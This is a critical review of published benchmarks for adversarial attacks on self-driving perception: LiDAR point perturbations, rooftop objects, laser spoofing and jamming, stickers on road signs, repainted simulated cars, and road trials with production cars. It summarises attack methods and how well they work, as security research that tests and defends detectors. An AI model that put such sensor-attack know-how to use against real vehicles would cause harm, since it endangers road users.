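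Average precision doesn't measure all of the damage. For objects the detectors still found on nuScenes, the attacks degraded the box's heading more than its size or position, which matters because a planner uses the heading to predict where a vehicle will go. Being close to the car didn't protect objects from moved points or the feature attack. Chandorkar and colleagues split each object's points into an inner and an outer half. Altering either half usually did similar damage, but removing inner points did more damage than removing outer ones.

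### Pillars and voxels in other tests

*LiDAR-SHIELD* contradicts this pattern for both moved and added points. On KITTI, moving points by up to 10 cm left the pillar detector PointPillars with 10.6% of its mAP and the voxel detector SECOND with 65.5%. The paper concludes that voxel detectors are the less sensitive type when points move. Adding points hurt PointPillars less than SECOND at all three limits.

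Both studies' results could be correct for their own tests, because the studies use different voxel detectors, datasets and attack objectives. One attack minimises confidence, and the other maximises the detector's whole training loss. "Moving points" is too loose a description to support a rule about pillars and voxels. *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* (Zhang, Hou and Yuan, 2022), the first broad benchmark of this kind, found that moving points was the most damaging of three attacks. That ranking also depends on what size of shift is compared with what number of added or removed points.

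The two recent studies also report conflicting results for LiDAttack. The attack had almost no effect in the table above, which Chandorkar and colleagues interpret as strong robustness to black-box attacks. But in *LiDAR-SHIELD*, a version of LiDAttack that adds only 20 points near each target and makes at most 1,000 queries cut SECOND's mAP on KITTI from 70.4 to 52.5. It is safer to conclude from the table only that one black-box attack failed with one set of settings.

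### A success rate with a confidence cut-off

Chandorkar and colleagues also report a success rate, but they change the usual rule in two ways. They leave out objects missed on the clean scan, which lowers the rate. They also count an attack as successful if the label is wrong or the confidence drops below 0.15, and the confidence rule can only raise the rate.

Their own comparison shows hardly any of the inflation they attribute to missed objects. On Waymo, at a threshold of 0.15, their rate differs from the standard one by at most 0.02 for any detector and attack listed. If the denominator were the only difference, a gap of 0.02 at a success rate of 50% would mean that the detector had missed just 4% of objects on clean scans. That seems too few, since the six detectors that Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari tested missed between 25% and 30% of the labelled cars on unaltered KITTI scans.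 Perhaps the "standard" rate already excludes missed objects, or perhaps the two changes cancel out. One can't tell, because they report only the absolute difference.

The threshold has a clearer effect. Averaged over the detectors, the success rate for each attack was as follows:

| Attack | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points moved | 70.2% | 70.2% | 72.4% | 74.2% |
| Points added | 49.8% | 49.8% | 53.0% | 56.2% |
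| Points removed | 48.8% | 48.8% | 51.5% | 54.1% |
| Features | 48.1% | 48.1% | 51.2% | 54.3% |

The authors prefer a threshold of 0.15 because the rate is flat up to that point and because planning software typically accepts boxes with confidences down to 0.10 or 0.15. But the flat stretch is suspicious because all four rates are identical to the last printed digit at 0.10 and 0.15, which would happen if the software had already discarded every box below 0.15. In that case, the flat stretch does not show where the best threshold lies. The rates rise by only 4 to 6 percentage points between 0.15 and 0.25, but that is enough to change the order of attacks with similar rates. Removing points has a slightly higher rate than the feature attack at 0.15 and a slightly lower one at 0.25.

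### Graded perturbations without an optimiser

If a detector fails under an optimised attack, the detector may be weak or the attack may be unusually good. Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari try to separate the two by applying fixed kinds of change that use no information from inside the model. Their scale has seven levels:

- Level 0 is the clean scan.
- Level 1 moves random points of an object in random directions.
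- Level 2 moves random points towards the object's centre.
- Level 3 moves the outermost points towards the centre.
- Level 4 adds or removes points at random places.
- Level 5 adds or removes points on the outside of the object.
- Level 6 is any optimised attack, which the authors leave to others.

Each test altered 25% or 50% of the points of each detected object in the KITTI validation set. Three runs of each test gave results that differed by at most 3%. Level 1 had little effect on any of the six detectors. With 50% of the points altered, level 2 reduced mAP to about 75% of its clean value, and level 5 reduced it to less than half. With 25% altered, several detectors recovered somewhat at level 4 or 5, so the levels are in order of severity only when 50% of the points are altered.

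Levels 1 and 2 also differ in both the direction and the distance that points move. Level 1 limits each movement to 1% of the diagonal of the object's box, or about 5 cm for a typical car. Level 2 has no such limit, so a point at the car's corner could move up to 2.5 m to the centre. The larger distance may explain more of the damage than the direction does.

Level 1 moves half of an object's points at random by up to about 5 cm, which hardly affects PointPillars on KITTI. The optimised attack in *LiDAR-SHIELD* moves every point in the scan by up to 5 cm and removes two thirds of the detector's mAP. Passing the lower levels is therefore weak evidence of security, but failing them is more informative because the failure occurs without an optimised search.

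The levels let researchers compare detectors under the same procedure, but not on identical scans. The software alters only the objects each detector found, inside the boxes it predicted, so every detector gets its own altered version of the dataset. Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari found no clear link between a detector's design and its robustness, a third answer to the question about pillars and voxels.

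### Objects on a car's roof

A physical object changes a LiDAR scan in a way consistent with the sensor's geometry, because the laser beams hit its surface instead of whatever was behind it. *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection* (2020) presents an object that hides a car from a detector when placed on the car's roof. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues developed a common test for physical object attacks in *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (2025), because differences in hardware and set-up had made earlier results hard to compare.

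The attack starts with a flattened sphere on a vehicle's roof, scaled by 0.7 m horizontally and 0.5 m vertically. An optimiser moves the vertices of the sphere's surface mesh, and the software calculates where simulated LiDAR beams would hit it. The budget consists of four measurements: how far the vertices moved, how smooth the surface is, the object's volume and the area it covers from above. The 44% success rate is the relative fall in mAP, not the share of cars that the detector missed.

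The most useful part of the test is the control, an unoptimised sphere, which plays the same role as the random patches in camera tests. On KITTI, the sphere cuts PointPillars' mAP for 3D boxes by 26.3%, compared with 44.3% for the optimised object. For PV-RCNN, another of the five detectors, the 2020 attack cuts it by only 7.0%, compared with 21.5% for the sphere. When Cheng and colleagues move the objects to a simulated dataset, the sphere does slightly more damage to SECOND (47.0%) than any optimised object. The 2020 paper had reported that a random object on the roof causes only a small drop.

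The 44.3% for PointPillars also depends on the scoring rule, and falls to 23.6% if one scores the boxes from above and ignores their height.

Cheng and colleagues call their framework device-agnostic, but although its formulas don't depend on a particular sensor, its results do. They simulate a 64-beam Velodyne whose beams are about 0.4 degrees apart, which leaves gaps of 14 cm at 20 m. An object half a metre high would catch three or four beams at that distance and only one or two at 50 m, and a sensor with fewer beams would record even less of it. They also set the strength of every return to zero because sensors record it differently, which makes the comparison cleaner but leaves out the object's material. The framework is therefore mainly useful for comparing optimisers or detectors on a fixed virtual sensor. Cheng and colleagues also printed an object and tested it with a real LiDAR,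 but they kept that test out of the protocol because physical set-ups are costly and not standardised.

### Lasers aimed at real sensors

A spoofing attack sends laser pulses into the LiDAR so that it records false returns. The attacker's equipment sets the perturbation budget. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of physical attacks, describes a method in which the attacker records an object with a LiDAR of the same model, then replays the pulses in step with the victim's scan. This can inject thousands of points. Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari cite limits of 6,000 points and an 80-degree angle, measured in an earlier spoofing study by Sato and other researchers. Most of their own altered scans have fewer than 6,000 changed points, but their attack alters every detected object at once, and those objects may lie well outside a single 80-degree wedge.

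Newer LiDAR sensors vary the timing of their pulses or give them a recognisable pattern, which makes it harder for an attacker to place false points precisely. An attacker can instead flood the receiver with pulses at a much higher rate than the sensor's own. According to *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026), this turns the scan into nearly random noise and hides the real objects. The limits on such an attack are better described by the laser's pulse rate, its distance from the car and how well the attacker can keep it aimed at the sensor than by a count of moved or added points.

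In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) mainly set out to solve the problem of aiming, which earlier demonstrations in controlled settings had left open. They built equipment that finds and tracks the LiDAR on a moving vehicle and aims the laser automatically, and they adapted the flooding attack to work against sensors with patterned pulses. They then tested a complete system, a vehicle with a 32-beam Velodyne and the open-source driving software Autoware.ai, on a closed private road at night with a licensed driver. For the attacks that remove objects, the vehicle drove at 5 km/h to avoid damage.

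A physical test shows which changes an attacker can make to a particular sensor's scans. The 5 km/h run includes the optics and the driving software, which the digital tests leave out, but it can't by itself establish what happens at road speed. *Navigating Threats* adds that newer LiDARs have different weaknesses from the first generation, so reports of spoofing results should include the sensor model and its protections, just as reports of image results should include the norm. Digital tests could apply the measured limits, for example by adding points only within one 80-degree wedge. None of these devices has an obvious way to shift every point in the scan freely by 10 cm.

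## Patches rendered onto photographs and simulated scenes

Anyone can stick a printed patch on a road sign without access to the car, but a trial with real signs and a real camera covers only a few views. Researchers often render patches in software instead, either onto photographs of real streets or onto objects in a driving simulator, so they can test detectors on thousands of images. How closely the resulting success rate matches that of a real patch depends on how well the software imitates size, angle and light.

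### The budget of a patch

Most authors limit a patch's area, either as a share of the object or as a share of the image. Both limits change meaning with distance. A camera with a focal length of $f$ pixels shows an object of width $W$ at distance $Z$ with a width in pixels of

$$w = \frac{fW}{Z}$$

In a camera with a focal length of 1,270 pixels, a stop sign 0.75 m wide spans about 95 pixels at 10 m and 24 at 40 m. An octagon's area is about 0.83 times the square of its width, so the sign covers roughly 7,500 pixels at 10 m and 470 at 40 m. A patch over 10% of the sign has about 750 pixels at 10 m and 47 at 40 m. The stated budget is the same at both distances, but 47 pixels make a square only about 7 pixels wide, too small for a detailed pattern.

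A limit on the share of the image has the opposite problem. In a 1600 × 900 image, 750 pixels are 0.05% of the total. At 40 m, that many pixels would cover the whole stop sign and some of the background.

An attacker's budget includes the position, number and colours of the patches as well as their area. A patch that can go anywhere in the image gives the attacker more freedom than one that has to stay on the sign, and two patches can cover separate parts of a sign that a single patch of the same total area can't. Printers reproduce fewer colours than screens, so a pattern that uses every pixel value may lose some of its effect on paper.

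The attacker also needs one pattern that works as the car approaches and the light changes. A common method, expectation over transformation, maximises the average loss over many random views:

$$\max_{P} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\mathcal{L}(r(x,P,t),\, \theta,\, y)\big]$$

Here $P$ is the patch, $T$ is the range of distances, angles and lighting, and $r(x,P,t)$ is the image $x$ with the patch rendered as it would look in view $t$. A narrower range makes the attack easier, so $T$ is part of the budget, just as the patch's area is.

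### Patches on photographed signs

Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) built the REAP benchmark from 8,433 images in Mapillary Vistas, a worldwide collection of street photographs. They worked out how a patch would look on each of 14,651 signs in these images.

To match the sign's pose, their software traces its outline, fits an ellipse or a polygon to it and picks four reference points. These determine a perspective transform that maps a flat patch onto the tilted sign. Triangular signs have only three such points, so the software uses a simpler transform for them. The researchers checked all the annotations by eye and corrected the errors.

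To match the lighting, the software looks at the range of pixel values on the photographed sign. On a scale from 0 to 1, it changes each patch value $P$ to

$$P' = \alpha P + \beta$$

where $\beta$ is the sign's 20th percentile and $\alpha$ is the difference between its 80th and 20th percentiles. If a shaded sign has percentiles of 0.1 and 0.4, black on the patch becomes 0.1 and white becomes 0.4. The pattern keeps only 30% of its contrast.

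Hingun and colleagues tested this rendering against 44 pairs of photographs showing 11 signs in four scenes, with and without a real patch. Its typical error in pixel value was 0.11, or 28 levels out of 255. No other method they tried did better, but this error is more than three times the usual 8-level budget of an image-wide attack, so the rendering can only be used to test patterns that survive fairly large colour errors.

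The attacker in REAP knows the detector and makes one patch for each class of sign. An attack succeeds if the detector finds the sign without the patch but misses or mislabels it with the patch. Signs that the detector misses without the patch don't count. The main benchmark has 100 classes of sign, and a simpler version, REAP-S, has 11 based on shape and size.

### Drawn signs and photographed signs

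For comparison, Hingun and colleagues ran the kind of digital test used in earlier papers. They pasted a drawing of each sign at random places on street photographs, rotated it by up to 15 degrees and did not adjust it for lighting. They chose the confidence thresholds so that each detector missed about the same share of unpatched signs in both tests. The table gives success rates in percent, first for the drawn signs and then for REAP-S.

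| Patch | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 inches | 73.1 / 39.2 | 88.6 / 38.9 | 56.9 / 28.0 |
| 10 × 20 inches | 88.3 / 56.1 | 91.1 / 52.8 | 72.6 / 38.4 |
| Two of 10 × 20 inches | 99.6 / 82.0 | 100.0 / 86.1 | 96.4 / 83.5 |

The drawn signs overstate the success rate in every case, by 29 to 50 percentage points for the smallest patch. On the 100-class version, that patch raised the share of missed signs by 11 to 18 points. (For REAP-S the paper's text gives 8 to 12 points, but its table shows 23 to 32.)

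REAP concludes that patches may be a smaller threat than people had believed. This is reasonable for the smallest patch, but the largest one succeeds on more than 80% of the signs in REAP-S. The paper's closing summary says that clearly visible patches fool an undefended model on less than 28% of signs, but that figure roughly matches only the result for DINO with the smallest patch.

They also conclude that success on drawn signs does not predict success on photographed ones. Their per-class results partly support this. On Faster R-CNN, the smallest patch succeeds on 98.8% of drawn circular signs but 26.2% of photographed ones, and on 99.9% of drawn small diamonds but 89.1% of photographed ones. However, the 11 classes rank similarly in the two tests, with a rank correlation of about 0.87 for Faster R-CNN (1 would mean an identical order).

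For YOLOF, seven classes reach 100% on the drawings but range from 25% to 89% on the photographs. The drawn test seems to fail mainly because it is too easy, which inflates the rates and hides differences between signs whose rates approach 100%. A researcher could still use it to find the sign classes most resistant to a patch.

Lighting accounts for less than half of the gap between the two tests. Without the lighting correction, the success rate on REAP-S rises by 14 points for Faster R-CNN and 23 points for YOLOF. Replacing the perspective transform with shifting and scaling changes mAP by only 1 to 3 points.

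The lighting correction, however, requires choosing a percentile. YOLOF's mAP under attack is 47.4 with the 20th percentile, 41.7 with the 5th and 50.4 with the 30th. Hingun and colleagues chose the 20th because it best matched their 44 photographs, so the reported success rates depend somewhat on that small sample.

### Ten inches or ten percent

Hingun and colleagues give patch sizes in inches in their REAP benchmark because a patch defined as covering 10% of the sign would require a different sticker for each size of sign. A photograph doesn't show a sign's true size, so they assume one standard US size per class. Stop signs, for example, come in widths of 24, 36 and 48 inches, but REAP treats them all as 36 inches wide. On a real 24-inch sign, its 10-inch patch therefore represents a sticker less than 7 inches wide.

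Each sign class therefore has a fixed percentage budget, and the percentages differ widely. Based on the assumed dimensions, the 10 × 10 inch patch covers about 6% of a large rectangular sign, 9% of a stop sign, 18% of a square sign and 23% of a small rectangular sign. The success rates on Faster R-CNN are 10.2%, 27.7%, 80.1% and 62.0%, respectively. Coverage only partly explains these results, but readers need to know both the patch's size in inches and the percentage of the sign it covers to understand them.

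The average of 39.2% also gives each class the same weight. Circular signs make up more than half of REAP-S and are fairly hard to attack, so weighting the classes by their number of signs would lower the average to about 32%.

The largest budget in REAP, two patches of 10 × 20 inches, covers 37% of the assumed stop sign and 72% of a square one. Stickers of that size hide much of what is printed on the sign, whatever their pattern. REAP doesn't test plain or randomly coloured stickers, so it is unclear how much of the 82% success rate on Faster R-CNN comes from the optimised pattern.

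The benchmark also includes detectors that the researchers trained on patched images. Against these, the smallest patch succeeds on 5.1% of signs for Faster R-CNN, 12.7% for YOLOF and 0.1% for DINO. On the 100-class version, the trained DINO misses fewer signs with the patch (1.8%) than without it (9.4%), and the researchers suspect that it has overfitted to the patches. When each photograph gets its own patch, the success rate against the trained Faster R-CNN rises to 16.0%. The researchers call their conclusion about robustness tentative. Other researchers have since compared patch defences in a separate benchmark.

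### Repainted cars in the DCI dataset

Two later benchmarks use CARLA, an open driving simulator, to test attacks on whole objects. *Benchmarking the Physical-world Adversarial Robustness of Vehicle Detection* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) introduced the smaller one, the DCI dataset, and *Exploring the Physical World Adversarial Robustness of Vehicle Detection* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes it at greater length.

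CARLA renders the street, a second program renders a car with the attacker's paint, and a mask combines the two images. The second program is necessary because CARLA can't provide the gradients the attacker needs to measure how each change of paint affects the image. CARLA supplies it with the car's position and the intensity, colour and direction of the light, so that the car matches the scene.

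The dataset's discrete part covers more than 20,000 positions, 40 angles and 15 distances. Its continuous part has seven scenes, including a car park and a left turn, each at clear noon, on a clear night and at a wet, cloudy sunset. The car is always the same Audi model. The size of the attack is unrestricted. The table gives the average precision for cars in the discrete part, with the original paint and with three published attacks.

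| Paint | YOLOv3 | YOLOv6 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.4 | 73.4 | 56.8 |
| FCA | 56.8 | 68.4 | 47.2 |
| ASA | 41.6 | 65.7 | 44.8 |
| DAS | 57.4 | 65.7 | 50.5 |

The average fall is 13.4 points for YOLOv3, 9.3 for Faster R-CNN and 6.8 for YOLOv6. (Both abstracts give 6.59 for YOLOv6, which doesn't match the table.) ASA causes an average fall of 14.5 points, about twice that of either other attack, though most of its lead comes from YOLOv3. On the other two detectors, ASA averages 9.9 points, compared with 7.3 for FCA and 7.0 for DAS. Zhang and colleagues don't name the source model for the paints. If it was YOLOv3, the largest fall in the table is a white-box result and the rest are transfer results.

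In the left-turn scene, the attacks often make the car easier to detect. At noon, YOLOv3's average precision is 42.2 with the original paint and 69.6 with DAS. Perhaps the original paint blends into the background there, and any bold pattern would stand out more. A random pattern would test this, but neither paper includes one. Jiang and colleagues' table of falls in average precision by scene has its labels one row off, so these increases appear as negative falls beside a stationary scene instead of the left turn.

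Both papers also say that results are similar in different weather, but this is not true of every scene. At the traffic circle, YOLOv3 scores 77.0 at noon and 39.0 at night before any attack. Both papers also suggest that attacks may be approaching a limit, because the precision-recall curves in the car park look alike under all three attacks. This is little more than a guess, given so few attacks and such large differences between scenes.

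### Clean and random textures in PADetBench

*PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 published attacks, eight on vehicles and twelve on pedestrians, against 48 detectors. The journal version (2025) covers 23 attacks and the same number of detectors, with more than 8,000 evaluations. All the detectors in the main tests were trained on COCO photographs rather than driving data.

For each attack, CARLA produces 7,200 images that combine three objects, ten kinds of weather, two camera elevations, eight directions, five distances and three locations. Every attack appears in exactly the same views. Lian and colleagues also render each view with a clean object and with one covered in random noise. They define the success rate as the relative fall in average recall:

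$$\text{ASR} = 1 - \frac{\text{AR}_{\text{attack}}}{\text{AR}_{\text{clean}}}$$

The table gives recall and average precision (in percent) for vehicles with a clean surface, with random noise, and with ACTIVE, one of the strongest vehicle attacks in the benchmark.

| Detector | Recall: clean / noise / ACTIVE | AP: clean / noise / ACTIVE |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 84.6 / 47.9 / 26.8 | 77.2 / 37.5 / 14.1 |
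| DETR | 74.6 / 32.8 / 23.2 | 63.6 / 11.4 / 4.8 |
| DDQ | 98.3 / 97.6 / 97.2 | 80.9 / 55.0 / 45.7 |
| EfficientNet | 97.7 / 97.4 / 91.2 | 88.1 / 71.1 / 50.6 |
| YOLOv5 | 97.5 / 97.9 / 96.7 | 88.6 / 76.0 / 74.4 |
| YOLOv6 | 98.5 / 98.2 / 96.8 | 90.7 / 82.4 / 74.7 |

Random noise alone has a "success rate" of 43% on Faster R-CNN, and five of the eight vehicle attacks do less damage to that detector than the noise. Without the noise control, all eight would appear to work. ACTIVE reaches 68%, or 44% if the baseline is the noisy car instead of the clean one. Unoptimised clothing and rooftop spheres also had effects in the tests described earlier, but here the control changes the conclusion about most of the attacks.

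Lian and colleagues name EfficientNet, the YOLO series, RTMDet and DDQ as the more robust detectors. The two YOLO models in the table are fairly robust in both recall and average precision. DDQ loses 1% of its recall to ACTIVE but 44% of its average precision, and EfficientNet loses 7% and 43%. Recall can stay high while confidence falls and false boxes accumulate, so it might greatly overstate how well DDQ would protect a car that ignores low-confidence boxes.

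An attack's success rate also depends on the measure used. The text reports success rates above 70% for ACTIVE, but in the recall results it never exceeds 69%. It reaches 82% on Faster R-CNN when measured by average precision. 3D²Fool removes only 11% of that detector's recall, but it was designed to fool depth estimation, so the low score is weak evidence of its quality.

Lian and colleagues covered the person's whole surface with each pattern because they found that patches on the front lost much of their effect from other directions. This gave many of the attacks a larger area than in their original papers, but most still had success rates below 20% against pedestrian detection. AdvTexture did best, and some attacks had negative rates because the bright pattern made the person easier to find.

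Published success rates are often higher than those in PADetBench. When the researchers removed rain, snow, fog, night and long distances from the tests, several attacks on YOLOv7 became notably more effective, even though the attacks themselves were unchanged.

### Agreement between photographs and simulators

In REAP, the street, the camera noise and the dirt on the signs are real, but the researcher can't choose the views. A set of photographs won't show the same sign at 10, 20 and 40 m in both sun and rain, which makes the effect of distance or weather hard to isolate. REAP also applies a single lighting correction to the whole patch, so it can't reproduce a shadow across half the sign or a reflection from glossy paper.

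A simulator can change one condition at a time and repeat each view exactly for every attack. But the roads, light and camera are all artificial, and detectors trained on photographs may fail on rendered images for reasons unrelated to an attack. In DCI's car park, the three detectors average only 29.7 with the original paint. To support the realism of their images, Lian and colleagues include a quiz that asks readers to pick out the simulated ones, although all of them are simulated. The quiz shows that the images can look convincing to people. REAP instead uses 44 photographs to measure the rendering error directly. Neither approach includes a moving car that responds to what it detects, which requires a road trial or a simulator that drives the car.

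YOLOv6 is more robust than Faster R-CNN in both simulator benchmarks. REAP is harder to compare because only Faster R-CNN and DINO appear by name in both it and PADetBench. In PADetBench, ACTIVE degrades DINO less than Faster R-CNN on both measures. DINO also does better on REAP-S with the two smaller patches. On the 100-class version of REAP, however, the order depends on the measure. The smallest patch raises the share of missed signs by 17.9 points for DINO and 11.1 for Faster R-CNN, but it lowers mAP by 7.8 points for DINO and 13.5 for Faster R-CNN.

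The two benchmarks also use different versions of DINO. REAP's has a Swin-Tiny backbone and was trained on traffic signs, while PADetBench's has a ResNet-50 backbone and was trained on COCO. The attacks differ too, since REAP puts small patches on signs and PADetBench mostly repaints cars and people. The published results therefore can't show whether detectors rank in the same order on photographs as in simulators. The later version of PADetBench includes some traffic signs, so researchers could place the same patches on the same kinds of sign in both benchmarks and test detectors with identical weights.

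## Road trials, production cars and driving simulators

To test whether a car would drive past an altered sign, researchers have filmed such signs from moving cars, driven production cars past them, or let a detector control the brakes of a simulated car. These tests differ in whether they count success per frame or per drive. One attack on stop signs succeeded in 71% of frames but 0% of drives.

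### Stickers on stop signs, 2017–2018

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign so that a classifier would read it as a speed limit sign. Their algorithm, RP₂, computed the stickers using full access to the classifier. They attacked two classifiers, LISA-CNN for US signs and GTSRB-CNN for German signs plus the US stop sign.

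The laboratory test used photographs of the sign from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. A photograph counted as a success only if the classifier gave the attack's exact target speed limit and had read the plain sign correctly from the same position. On LISA-CNN, stickers that imitated graffiti succeeded in 10 of the 15 photographs (66.67%), and a more abstract design succeeded in all 15. The graffiti design failed only at 10 feet or less. On GTSRB-CNN, the abstract design succeeded in 12 of 15.

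For the drive-by test, the researchers mounted a smartphone on a car, drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph and classified every tenth video frame. The abstract design succeeded in 84.8% of these frames on LISA-CNN and 87.5% on GTSRB-CNN.

In both tests, the researchers cropped each image to the sign by hand before classifying it. With a looser, partly random crop, the abstract design produced the chosen speed limit in 70% of images on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN. It produced a wrong label of any kind in 90% of images on LISA-CNN and 100% on GTSRB-CNN.

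A driving system must detect a sign before it can classify it. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran the detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the photographs and videos from the sticker study. Both detected the altered signs "about as well as the true stop signs". Lu and colleagues published videos but no detection rates, because they considered the effect too strong to need a significance test.

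They attributed this to the cropping, because a tight crop resized to the classifier's 32 × 32 pixels removes most of the effect of distance and viewing angle. A detector has to predict its own box, which is usually a little off-centre, so the stickers appear in slightly different places each time. Its input also includes more pixels of the sign and some of the surrounding street.

Besides involving a different task, the detector experiment was a transfer test, because RP₂ had computed the stickers on the classifiers. The two groups also couldn't use the same definition of success, because the YOLO model was trained on COCO, which has a class for stop signs but none for speed limits. Both results can therefore be correct. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical object that fooled a detector, not that detectors were immune.

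Within months, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017), by Lu and two of the same colleagues, presented new signs that fooled Faster R-CNN, though it again found that the detector reliably detected the original stickered signs. Eykholt's group confirmed in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) that the original perturbations were not enough to fool detectors. They extended RP₂ to make a detector miss a stop sign or report one that wasn't there. *ShapeShifter* (2018) describes a physical attack on Faster R-CNN that uses changes a person would probably notice.

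*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) also objects that the stickered signs are "far from subtle" and that an attacker could more easily put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs even if nobody attacks them. This is a good argument against treating one misread sign as a crash, although a car that copes with a missing sign might still obey a false one.

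### Four production cars

Seven years after the sticker study, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested such attacks on production cars. They borrowed or rented four of these five models: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. To protect the manufacturers, they identify the cars only by number in their results. Car 1 recognises stop signs, cars 3 and 4 recognise speed limit signs, and car 2 recognises both.

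They reproduced three attacks that hide signs from detectors: RP₂ and the later SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). None had public code. They computed each attack on YOLOv5 and on Faster R-CNN, which gave six altered stop signs and six altered 25 mph signs. All of these were black-box transfer attacks on the cars.

The tests took place in afternoon sun on the roof of a car park. A driver started about 50 m from the sign and passed it at 5 mph, three times for each combination. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display a stop sign before passing it, or a speed limit sign while passing it. All the cars displayed the plain signs in every run. The table gives the number of successful attacks.

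| Attack and source model | Car 1, stop sign | Car 2, stop sign | Cars 2, 3 and 4, speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂, YOLOv5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| RP₂, Faster R-CNN | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| SIB, YOLOv5 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| SIB, Faster R-CNN | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| FTE, Faster R-CNN | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |

Six of 90 runs (6.67%) succeeded, and 28 of the 30 combinations of attack, source model, car and sign never worked. The original papers reported transfer rates of 18.9% for RP₂, 46.1% for SIB and 89.8% for FTE, an average of 51.6%.

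The overall rate is a poor measure of the risk to any one car. Both successful combinations hid the stop sign from car 2, and each worked in every run. An attacker who could test signs on that model in advance would pick one of those two. Three runs are too few to rule out occasional success for the other combinations, because an attack that works 30% of the time still fails all three runs about a third of the time.

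The fall from 51.6% to 6.67% also has several causes. The first figure comes from individual frames on public models and the second from a car's display. Wang, Xie and colleagues also tested their own versions of the attacks on six public detectors. The share of frames without a detection averaged 42.6% for RP₂, 38.9% for SIB and 35.7% for FTE. FTE's average was therefore less than half its published rate even on public detectors.

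The low speed probably helped the cars detect the sign. At 5 mph, a car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 m. At 25 mph, it takes 4.5 seconds and captures about a fifth as many frames. The attacks might succeed more often at normal speeds.

Wang, Xie and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. They counted all the sales of five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four brands. The tested cars came from popular brands, but that doesn't establish that a brand's other models would behave the same way. The test also checked only what the car displayed, with a person driving and no car required to brake for a sign.

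### Signs that the car remembers

During these tests, the researchers noticed that some cars kept displaying a sign after it had left the camera's view. They parked each car, held up a plain sign beside the road for one or three seconds and then hid it. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past the place where it had been. Cars 2, 3 and 4 retained the sign in every run, even after a minute, and cleared a stop sign only when they passed its position. Car 1 never retained it. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a lost object for no more than about three seconds.

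If a car stores the signs it detects, it needs to detect each sign only once. A hiding attack therefore has to work whenever the car could store the sign, but an attack that makes a false sign appear has to work only once.

Wang, Xie and colleagues turned this into two new success rates. Suppose that a detector can normally see a sign from a distance $d$, that the car travels at speed $v$ and that it stores a sign after detecting it for a time $t$. The approach then contains $m = d/(vt)$ stretches in which the car could store the sign. Researchers usually measure frame-level success over $n$ distance ranges, so the formulas spread the $m$ stretches evenly over them:

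$$\text{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \left(f_{\text{HA}}^{\,i}\right)^{m/n} \qquad\qquad \text{SysAA} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} \left(1-f_{\text{AA}}^{\,i}\right)^{m/n}$$

SysHA is the rate for hiding attacks, and SysAA is the rate for appearing attacks. The terms $f_{\text{HA}}^{\,i}$ and $f_{\text{AA}}^{\,i}$ are the shares of frames in range $i$ in which the hiding attack and the appearing attack work, respectively.

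For example, an approach might have three ranges and three stretches, in which an attack works in 95%, 90% and 20% of frames, an average of 68%. If the attack hides a sign, SysHA is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.20, or 17%. If it creates a false sign, SysAA is 1 − 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.80, or 99.6%.

Two differences quoted in the study come from calculations of this kind. Both calculations assume that the approach has five stretches and that the attack works in 50% of frames in each. SysHA is then 0.5⁵, or 3.1%, and SysAA is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 96.9%.

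- The "93.8%" is the gap in percentage points between an appearing attack and a hiding attack with the same frame-level success (96.9 − 3.1).
- The "about 50%" is the gap between the frame-level rate and the new rate for one attack (50 − 3.1, or 46.9 points, for hiding, and the same for appearing).

Neither number measures what happened in a car. The study says the first gap is at least 93.8%, but that is the largest possible gap for up to five stretches, and for two stretches the gap is at most 50 points. The second gap can be slightly larger than stated and reaches 53 points for a hiding attack that works in 67% of frames.

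The new rates substantially change the results for published attacks. When the attacker has full knowledge of the detector, RP₂ succeeds in 56.8% of frames but has a SysHA of only 6.6%. The corresponding figures are 47.5% and 5.2% for FTE, and 87.1% and 45.1% for SIB. In transfer tests, SIB's hiding attack works in more frames than its appearing attack, but its SysHA is only 12.4%, while the appearing attack's SysAA is 64.2%.

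Wang, Xie and colleagues suggest that memory may be a major reason why the attacks failed on production cars. Their stop-sign results don't support this, because car 1, which has no memory, detected all six altered signs, while car 2, which has memory, missed two. Two cars are too few to refute the idea, but other differences between their detectors matter too.

SysHA is also of limited use for judging whether a car would stop in time. It counts an attack as failed if the sign is detected 5 m away, because the display would then show the sign. But at 25 mph, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 10 m to stop, so it would still run the sign. RP₂ hides the sign in the fewest frames (10.0%) between 5 and 10 m away, where a detection can still update the display but comes too late for a car at that speed to stop.

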